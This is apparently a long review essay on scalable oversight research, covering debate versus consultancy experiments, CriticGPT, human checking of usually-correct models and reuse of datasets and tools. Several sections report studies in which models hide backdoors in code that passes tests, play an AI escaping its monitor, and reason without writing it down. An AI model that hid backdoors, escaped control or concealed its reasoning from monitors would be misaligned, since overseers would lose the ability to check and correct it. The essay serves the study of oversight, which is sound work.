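Debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points. Using two consultants who ignored each other was enough to gain 7 of those points, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and little of it can have come from rebuttal. Training may also explain some of the remaining 2 points, since a debater that practises against an opponent has less to gain from tricks. As the debaters improved, they quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, better than the consultants' did.

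Ordinary consultancy was also easy to beat because judges often agreed with the consultant. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge did so 72% of the time in this study. Arnesen and colleagues report that in the earlier tournament study, a similar judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees with an ordinary consultant will be right only half the time, which explains most of debate's 22-point advantage in the experiment where a model judged GPT-4-Turbo.

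Because real assistants usually say what they think is right, Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. They compared these with debates where one side did the same. When the judge could not see the text, consultancy now led to more correct decisions than debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equal.

Debate may still be the better way to supervise a model. Suppose a model picks the right answer to 90 questions out of 100. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90% but catches none of its ten mistakes. Another judge, after hearing debates, catches five of the mistakes but also rejects eight right answers. That judge scores only 87%, but a developer who trains the model on these verdicts will stop rewarding half of its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found this kind of trade-off. Consultants persuaded judges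 about equally well whether they were right or wrong. Judges of debates were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat worse at recognizing when it had chosen correctly.

### Critiques of real code

Most of this work still used short science fiction stories, but OpenAI applied its earlier work on critiques to something closer to commercial use, the code that ChatGPT writes for users. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

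OpenAI needed people to rate the critiques, but a person who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has missed it. So it paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the code, knowing which bug a good critique should find. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

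In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed code themselves. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

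This is a harder test than the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which labellers could do the whole task in about ten minutes, and the main finding held. But McAleese and colleagues thought the biggest reason the human reviewers did worse was that they wrote shorter reviews, followed by their lack of specialist knowledge and then the difficulty of the bugs. As in the early experiments, part of the problem was that the overseers were not thorough enough, which more time or better pay might have improved.

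CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced much more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers contributed mostly by deleting complaints, which was still useful because a false complaint can lead a rater to mark down good code.

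McAleese and colleagues could adjust how thorough the critic was, but a more thorough critic also made more false complaints. They didn't know which balance would produce the best model, because finding out would have meant training separate models on ratings made with different critics, which was too expensive. The study shows that critiques help people find bugs, but it assumes that finding more bugs leads to better-behaved models.

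The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, and asked people to recheck those where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down answers rated flawless by that much only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reviewers could see its critiques, while the 6% comes from answers that were not selected this way. The comparison shows that CriticGPT is good at choosing which answers deserve a second look, but not that it makes raters four times as good at finding faults.

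McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT models of several sizes. They estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much computing power to catch as many planted bugs. This is an extrapolation on one kind of bug, but it suggests that a few months of collecting the right data improved bug detection as much as waiting for a much larger model would have.

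### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Results in 2024 were much weaker when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, nothing was hidden from the judge. The ninth combined questions with pictures, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models each served as judge.

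Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all three kinds of task. The more demanding comparison is with a judge who simply answers the question. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse after reading a debate than by answering alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better, with about a 4% probability of so large a difference arising by chance.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
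- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro matter most here because these models were weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Together, these results suggest a small benefit or none. One result significant at the 4% level, among several comparisons, is weak evidence.

More skilful debaters might not have changed this, because the logic puzzles seem to need better judges. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it. In the debates about hidden stories, by contrast, human judges mostly went wrong because the honest debater had argued badly, so better debaters would help there.

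Khan and colleagues had already tried similar debates and given up on them. GPT-4 debaters did not improve Claude 2's performance as a judge on MMLU. Models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer in mathematics or general knowledge, which makes the judge appear accurate without testing it. On GPQA, GPT-4 seemed to lack the scientific knowledge to argue persuasively for either side, as Bowman had predicted a few months before. The team advised others to use hidden texts for now and return to this kind of debate with the next generation of models.

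At least one group got a better result without waiting for that generation. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters*, noted that both earlier teams had used models without extra training. They trained the judges, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini could then supervise debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4o, with no information hidden from the judges. Their questions tested knowledge more than reasoning, so this may not help with logic puzzles. But Kenton and colleagues had suspected that their judges did badly partly because developers train models to answer questions and not to judge arguments, and this result supports that suspicion.

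None of these studies had people judge a model that knew more than they did with access to all the same information, so in 2024 nobody could say whether people would do better than GPT-3.5 under those conditions. In 2023 no one had said in advance what result would count against debate. Dan Valentine, who had run the human trials for Khan's team, later suggested in a forum comment that once GPT-5 came out, GPT-4 should judge its debates with access to the same information. Valentine would think less of debate if this didn't improve on GPT-4's own answers on tasks where GPT-5 was far ahead.

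## Experiments with models at and above expert level, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 researchers no longer had to wait for a model that knew more than its overseers. They could vary the capability gap by choosing overseers and models from several generations, and they could ask people to check a model that was usually right. Good test questions had become harder to find. For one of the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) surveyed the available tests and found that most either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

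### Guards and Houdinis

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a contest between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Models of widely varying ability played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the Guards.
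- In Debate, the Guard is a judge who chooses between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates, and decides after five turns whether the AI got out.

Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

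chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves it with 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a curve that is flat at both ends. A model too weak to follow a game gains nothing from a small increase in general ability. Above some threshold, its play improves steadily until it is perfect and extra ability stops helping. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game. The pattern makes the worry about running experiments too early or too late more exact, because a team whose models all fell on the first flat stretch would conclude that ability makes no difference.

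In Debate and Wargames, stronger models did better as Guards but not as Houdinis. In Mafia, both sides improved, but Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case because Houdinis improved faster than Guards, though this was mostly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

A superhuman system might be too capable for any trusted overseer to check directly, so Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every check does. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. The Guard then beats a Houdini 400 points more capable 50% of the time. Two steps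 of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together, so the chain helps. If equally capable players are evenly matched instead, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time and two 200-point steps together succeed only 6% of the time, so the chain makes oversight less likely to succeed.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate the chance of success for a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game.

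| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so Debate's large lead over the rest is less impressive than it looks. The estimates fall further for larger gaps. They depend on straight lines fitted to the ratings and on the assumption that each step succeeds or fails independently. The Houdinis were also models that researchers had instructed to misbehave. I would not treat 10% as a forecast for any real system, but the results are hard to reconcile with the hope that a chain of weaker models will automatically keep a stronger one in check.

 

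The Debate result has another weakness. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally hard while the judges got stronger. The stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being any better at weighing the arguments.

### People checking a model that is usually right

A real assistant is usually right, unlike the consultants in most earlier experiments, so agreeing with it is a good policy except on the questions where oversight matters. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

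In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions included the cross-examination techniques that had seemed to help Bowman's participants in 2022, such as asking about each option separately. Half the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before questioning GPT-3.5.

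Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and the two groups' improvement did not differ significantly. Reading both arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones an overseer is needed for. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

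Participants in the first study had spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave them 48 questions over several weeks and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one on the web. The freelancers all saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and the answers were again correct 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. A separate group of ten people did the research without AI.

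| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer, its suggestions and web research | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only (ten people) | 73% | 12 points |

Researchers did not improve on GPT-4's score by spending hours checking its answers. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have pulled everyone's scores towards GPT-4's, which would help the weakest researchers and hold back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

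After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering later recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, in which someone who expects an answer to be right counts every true statement in it as support for the conclusion. The suggestions did not solve the problem, and specialists thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

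The team also reanalysed the data from Bowman's 2022 experiment. On the MMLU questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant. Many may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. Doing so would be enough to outperform both the person alone and the model alone, but it relies on people knowing the answers to questions the model gets wrong, and there are fewer of these each year. This strategy does not explain the improvement on QuALITY, where no participant had read the whole story.

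Both models in these studies dated from 2023. The researchers needed questions on which people did little better than guessing and the model was right three times in four, and the idea of comparing overseers with someone who always agrees with the model, but they did not need the latest systems. As of July 2025, they knew of no public experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten human judges who only heard a leading modern model argue for the answer it chose.

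### Finding out what the user wants

Wentworth's business owner had trouble partly because the lawyer could not tell what the owner wanted. Zhou and colleagues worked on this problem with models that could build a working website from a written description.

Their system starts from a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, and breaks it into a tree of small decisions. The user picks or ranks options, or replies "don't know" or "don't care", and the system revises the remaining questions after each answer. A model then writes a requirements document. Each of the 37 test cases had a target document describing a real website, and the score was the share of the target's requirements that the new document met.

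| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Open conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is relative, with Gemini rising from 35.9% to 55.4%. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, Gemini improved by 19% and Claude gained only about two points.

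The simulated non-expert in these runs was given the full target requirements. Few people ordering a website have such a detailed list in mind, so the scores mostly measure how well the questions draw out wishes the user already has. One real non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and their documents also improved over the conversation.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". This signal requires no expertise, but it raised the average score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the target document raised the score to 55.9%, so most of the gain came from information that a real non-expert could not have supplied.

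### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In 2024, debates that hid nothing from the judge produced mixed results, and nobody could predict when debate should work. Elasky and colleagues later proposed a condition that a team can check beforehand.

In this experiment, a strong model answers a programming problem or a puzzle about patterns in grids. The same model, acting as critic, then agrees or disagrees with the answer and explains why. A weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. Neither role requires the strong model to defend a position it would not have chosen. In the comparison condition, the strong model defends its answer and there is no critic. The scoring gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approves every answer scores badly.

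| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +7 or +14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | No significant change |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | No significant change |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14 points |
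| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +16 points |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same.

For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. When there was a critic, the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing that benefited from a critic.

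The same researchers had linked debate's success elsewhere to the judge's level of ability. Here the judge's ability to solve the problem was a poor guide to whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight and still benefited greatly. Comparing the critic with the judge is a more useful test, and a team could use it to judge whether a debate experiment was premature before running it. However, Elasky and colleagues found the pattern in only five pairings, and it might not hold in others.

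### Marking answers without an expert

In all of these experiments, someone could grade the answers. Cotra had discussed in an appendix what to do when no expert can do this, and by 2026 researchers had several partial substitutes for expert grading.

Proof checkers, the most reliable method, accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. They can't check medical advice or a research plan, because nobody can state these as theorems. Automatic software tests cover more practical work but are less conclusive, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody tried, as programs with backdoors had to do in Engels's experiment.

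Another approach uses experts who each know only part of the answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that a heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a difficult case but can still rule out heart disease. For a multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers know that option is wrong.

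That is enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has four options, and the model chooses the option that a specialist has ruled out 10% of the time. There are three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so the model must be choosing a wrong option about 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 70%. In general, with K options and a model that avoids the ruled-out option with frequency q:

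accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Each judgement carries less information than a full answer. In this example, Yin and colleagues' formula requires about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 known answers. If specialists wrongly rejected the correct option 5% of the time, a perfect model would appear to score only about 95%. The method also needs a fixed list of options, exactly one of them correct, with a specialist for each, so it does not cover open-ended work or problems where the difficulty lies in combining several fields.

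Researchers can also judge a model's work by waiting to see what happens. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models could match the tasks and methods that a field took up, but they rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. This scoring needs no expert to predict the future, but it rewards guessing what people will do, and a brilliant idea that everyone ignored would count as a miss. So *IdeaTaste* also had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak rather than overlooked, but this check depends on experts again. Waiting is also slow, and it is no use for checking advice about a disaster that people need to prevent the first time.

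The last substitute is a weaker model, which replaces the overseer but not the marker, as in the weak-to-strong experiments that Burns and colleagues began. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a newer study of the same problem and raises the prospect of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. A weaker model can stand in for the human in an experiment on such code, but somebody still has to know whether the code is good. Weaker models also don't necessarily behave like people. Carro and colleagues found that humans corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker models did not.

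### When the experts disagree

Most of these methods do not cover judging research ideas. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has called for tests of such work, including research advice, because people will use models for tasks without a uniquely verifiable solution.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built one for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in groups of three, with each group addressing a single question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, and each group of proposals was scored by four of them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

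Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The final test, which also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, contains 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

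Low agreement limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and each researcher identifies it with probability a, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

| Agreement between researchers | Implied accuracy of each researcher | Score of a perfect judge |
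|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% |

The last two columns are the same because a perfect judge can score no higher than the accuracy of the people who supplied the answers. With the unfiltered judgements, a perfect judge would have scored about 62%, so an oversight method that produced perfect judgements would have looked like a failure. The calculation is rough because the researchers who supplied the answers were selected for confidence and may have been more accurate than those who checked them, and because any mistakes the two groups shared would make their agreement overstate the accuracy of the answers.

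Some of the disagreements had no correct resolution. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which is easy to fix, and 23% to different expectations about what would work, which an experiment might settle. Another 21% came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and a better judge could not settle those without adopting somebody's priorities.

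Filtering raised the highest achievable score, but it kept only the pairs on which a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it, which are presumably the pairs where people need the least help. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and most of the other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement in oversight.

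### Reasoning that overseers cannot read

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026).

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they do write. Experiments on older models that lacked these abilities could not have shown this. A model that can solve a hard problem only by writing out its reasoning gives the overseer something to read, so a team studying only such models might have concluded that reading a model's reasoning was a dependable safeguard. On the other hand, researchers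 can detect a decline in how much the written reasoning reveals only if they have measurements from before it began.

### How far above human level to aim

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that methods such as debate and iterated amplification will work on arbitrarily powerful systems. He thinks researchers should instead focus on models whose general ability is around human level or somewhat above it, even if they are far better than people in particular fields. Better oversight of such models could help people control them, get useful safety research out of them, or eventually decide whether to trust them with more.

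Greenblatt is most enthusiastic about studies that assume the model is trying to subvert its overseers, and about catching models that exploit flaws in how people score them. He also wants work on subjects where answers are hard to check, such as philosophy, strategy and safety research. On this view, the models of 2025 and 2026 are close to the systems researchers are preparing for, so researchers have to extrapolate much less from their experiments. They also have less time to prepare, because those systems are already arriving.

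Another researcher replied that he shared the doubts about using weaker models to bootstrap the oversight of stronger ones, but thought other strategies might work far above human level. In particular, people might learn to use what the strong model itself knows. He considered it reasonable for some researchers to aim at much more capable systems. He also found it plausible that something like debate could keep working at any level of ability, though probably only with substantial new ideas.

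## Which tools, data and practices later research reused

Cotra expected early projects to leave know-how and infrastructure for later ones. Researchers usually state where their questions, prompts and training data came from, so readers can check part of this prediction. But reuse alone doesn't show that starting early was worthwhile, because someone else might have made the same thing by the time it was needed. The record is also incomplete, since companies publish little about their internal tools and researchers rarely cite what they learned from failed pilots.

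### Two sets of questions

Oversight researchers have reused the reading test QuALITY more than any other dataset, although it was not made for oversight. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could understand long documents, at a time when most of the best models could process only a few hundred words. They hired 22 writers and paid 45 other people to check the questions. The 6,737 questions cost $9.10 each, or about $61,000 in total.

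Debate researchers benefited from how Pang and colleagues had checked their questions. Five people tried each question with only 45 seconds to search the text, and a question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong. Other people read the whole text, then marked the most tempting wrong answer and how much of the text a reader would need to answer correctly. Pang and colleagues collected these two judgements as feedback for the question writers. In later debates, the dishonest side often had to defend the most tempting wrong answer, and Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from a sentence or two of the story.

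Every debate study from 2022 to 2024 that hid a story from the judge used QuALITY for at least some of its questions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues included it among their nine tasks partly to compare their results with earlier work. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the same hidden-story debates to make models better at generalising. Outside debate, *L-Eval* (2023) used 202 of the questions in a general test of long-document reading. *L-Eval* reported that paragraphs extracted from the text were enough to answer most QuALITY questions, which may be one reason quotations alone helped judges so much.

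Oversight researchers had begun to move away from the hidden-story setting by 2024. McAleese and colleagues called it "invaluable" for early research but said that methods now had to work in more realistic settings. Carro and colleagues chose a different task in 2026, partly because hiding a text from the judge creates only one kind of gap between judge and debater.

QuALITY would have existed without any oversight research, so it is poor evidence for starting now. The early debate researchers contributed by finding a new use for it.

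People have mostly used GPQA, by contrast, to rank models, although its builders hoped it would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", as quoted in *Safetywashing*. Kenton and colleagues did run debates on it, including a version in which the debaters had an article explaining the answer and the judge did not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the Diamond subset as "a standard frontier evaluation" and uses its questions to study whether the structure of a model's written reasoning reveals a wrong answer.

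Without GPQA, someone else would probably have made a similar test, because developers needed hard science questions to tell their models apart. GPQA also includes scores from skilled outsiders who were paid to spend half an hour on each question with web access. Developers had less reason to pay for these scores, which oversight experiments need but model rankings don't, so the scores might not exist without GPQA. Oversight researchers could use them only briefly before models became too good.

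### Comparisons, quotations and judges

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023, and most debate experiments since then have included some version of it. Kenton and colleagues added a version in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and Elasky and colleagues used only that version in their main comparisons. In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposed that two experts work together to settle their disagreements. It compared this method with debate, an unaided judge and the two-consultant design that Arnesen and colleagues introduced.

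Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that all these comparisons measured the wrong thing. Earlier studies counted how often the judge was right. But a judge who believes everything a model says will usually be right if the model is usually honest. In their check on school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. They proposed measuring how much an adviser gains by telling the truth:

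score = log(judge's belief in an honest adviser's answer) − log(judge's belief in a dishonest adviser's answer)

If the judge gives the honest adviser's answer a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest adviser's answer 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes every adviser gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores 0, however accurate that judge is. In a small trial with 100 questions, where only the advisers had a calculator, debate scored best and consultancy did worse than a judge who listened to no adviser.

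Michael and colleagues contributed a specific way to compare debate with a single adviser that other teams could copy, which made those teams' results easier to compare. Someone else would almost certainly have thought of the general comparison. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment had already questioned one assistant, an arrangement that Kenton and colleagues describe as similar to consultancy in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

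Verified quotations, which software has checked against the story, spread in the same way, but only to experiments where the text is hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* credits Radhakrishnan's work at Anthropic for its version, and Kenton and colleagues used a similar tool. Without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Khan and colleagues expected other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also cite a 2022 paper by Jacob Menick, Geoffrey Irving and others about training models to support their answers with verified quotes, so researchers would probably have adopted this idea, too, anyway.

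Most of these teams also asked judges for probabilities. Michael and colleagues scored these with a statistical rule that long predates debate research. Accurate probabilities mattered more to Arnesen and colleagues, because their debater's reward depended on the judge's confidence. GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident when asked for a percentage, so they trained it and then read its confidence from the probability it gave to each debater's name.

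The practices had become less common by 2026, as this table of six debate studies shows.

| Study | Hidden QuALITY stories | Consultancy | Verified quotations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | First use | Yes | People |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | People and off-the-shelf models |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | One task of nine | Yes, plus free choice of answer | Three tasks of nine | Off-the-shelf models |
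| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Three versions | Yes | Model trained on people's decisions |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Off-the-shelf model |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | No | Free choice of answer | No | Off-the-shelf models |

### Transcripts and software

The training data that Arnesen and colleagues used is the clearest case of early oversight work saving later researchers effort. They trained their debater on the student debates that Michael and colleagues had released and on GPT-4 debates from Khan and colleagues. They trained their judge on the human decisions in both studies and based their prompts on Khan's.

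Replacing these records would have taken a lot of time and money. Michael and colleagues spent about six months collecting 413 debates and consultancies, and Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of judging. GPT-4's debates were useful for training another model even though later models would soon argue better.

The reuse is well documented, but two of the three people who reused the transcripts, David Rein and Julian Michael, had also worked on the 2023 study. The transcripts may not have been essential. Radhakrishnan's team had trained a debater with rewards from a model judge, and Arnesen and colleagues could have tried the same from the start. The transcripts probably saved them months of work, but it is unclear whether the experiment would have failed without them.

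There is less evidence that anyone reused the software. Kenton and colleagues based their setups and prompts on Khan's whenever they could, but no later paper appears to state that it builds on Khan's released code. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published a package called SOlib so that researchers could describe a new oversight method in a short piece of code and test it against other methods, but no later paper appears to have used it. Researchers may have read either program for ideas without saying so. Adapting another team's program can take longer than writing a new one, whereas copying a prompt is easy.

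### From Reddit summaries to ChatGPT

The most consequential reuse was of the method from the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say they followed the method of that study and of the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues. They applied it to GPT-3, using requests that people had typed into OpenAI's own service instead of Reddit posts. Only about 4% of these requests asked for a summary.

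OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train its InstructGPT models. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT that November, it said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT" with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations, with suggestions from a model.

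OpenAI also inherited two problems it already knew about. It acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and said this was because trainers preferred longer answers, as the summary labellers had, and because the model had been over-optimised for its reward, for which it cited the summarisation study. Researchers had recognised both problems in 2020 but had not found a reliable fix for either.

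RLHF is one of the best-documented cases of reuse, and it has lasted. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that developers still typically use it, or a variant with AI ratings, for work that software cannot check. However, the labellers in the original study could judge the summaries themselves. The study is therefore strong evidence for practising on human feedback early, but it provides little evidence about experiments with overseers who know less than the model.

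Researchers would probably have applied RLHF to language models anyway. Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that used human feedback for dialogue, translation and story writing between 2018 and 2020. This fits Cotra's guess that the summarisation team was about a year ahead.

### From critiques of summaries to CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues say they followed Saunders and colleagues in CriticGPT's basic design. The bugs planted in their code also resemble the flaws that labellers had hidden in summaries two years earlier.

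The later critic project combined work from the 2022 paper with resources OpenAI had built for ChatGPT. Almost all of the code came from OpenAI's RLHF data, the reviewers came from the pool of people who trained ChatGPT, and the critic started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT. An outside team with only the 2022 paper would have found the project much harder to repeat.

But the basic idea needed little research by 2024. Ordinary ChatGPT, when asked to review code, also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and programmers would have discovered this for themselves. The earlier work more plausibly helped OpenAI train a better critic and measure whether it was reporting problems that didn't exist.

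In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to add models like CriticGPT to the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. There appears to be no public account of whether it finished.

### People who stayed with the problem

Researchers may have carried some of what they learned from one study to the next themselves, rather than through shared data or code. Jan Leike is an author of the 2017 study behind the robot backflip, the InstructGPT paper, the 2022 critique study and the CriticGPT paper. Long Ouyang worked on the Reddit summaries, the book summaries, the critiques and InstructGPT. OpenAI thanked both Leike and Ouyang in its announcement of ChatGPT. Samuel Bowman is an author of QuALITY, both of Parrish's debate studies, the 2022 sandwiching experiment, GPQA and two later debate studies.

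This is weak evidence that early projects build lasting skill. People who care about a problem tend to keep working on it, and we can't tell from a list of authors whether their first study made the next one better.

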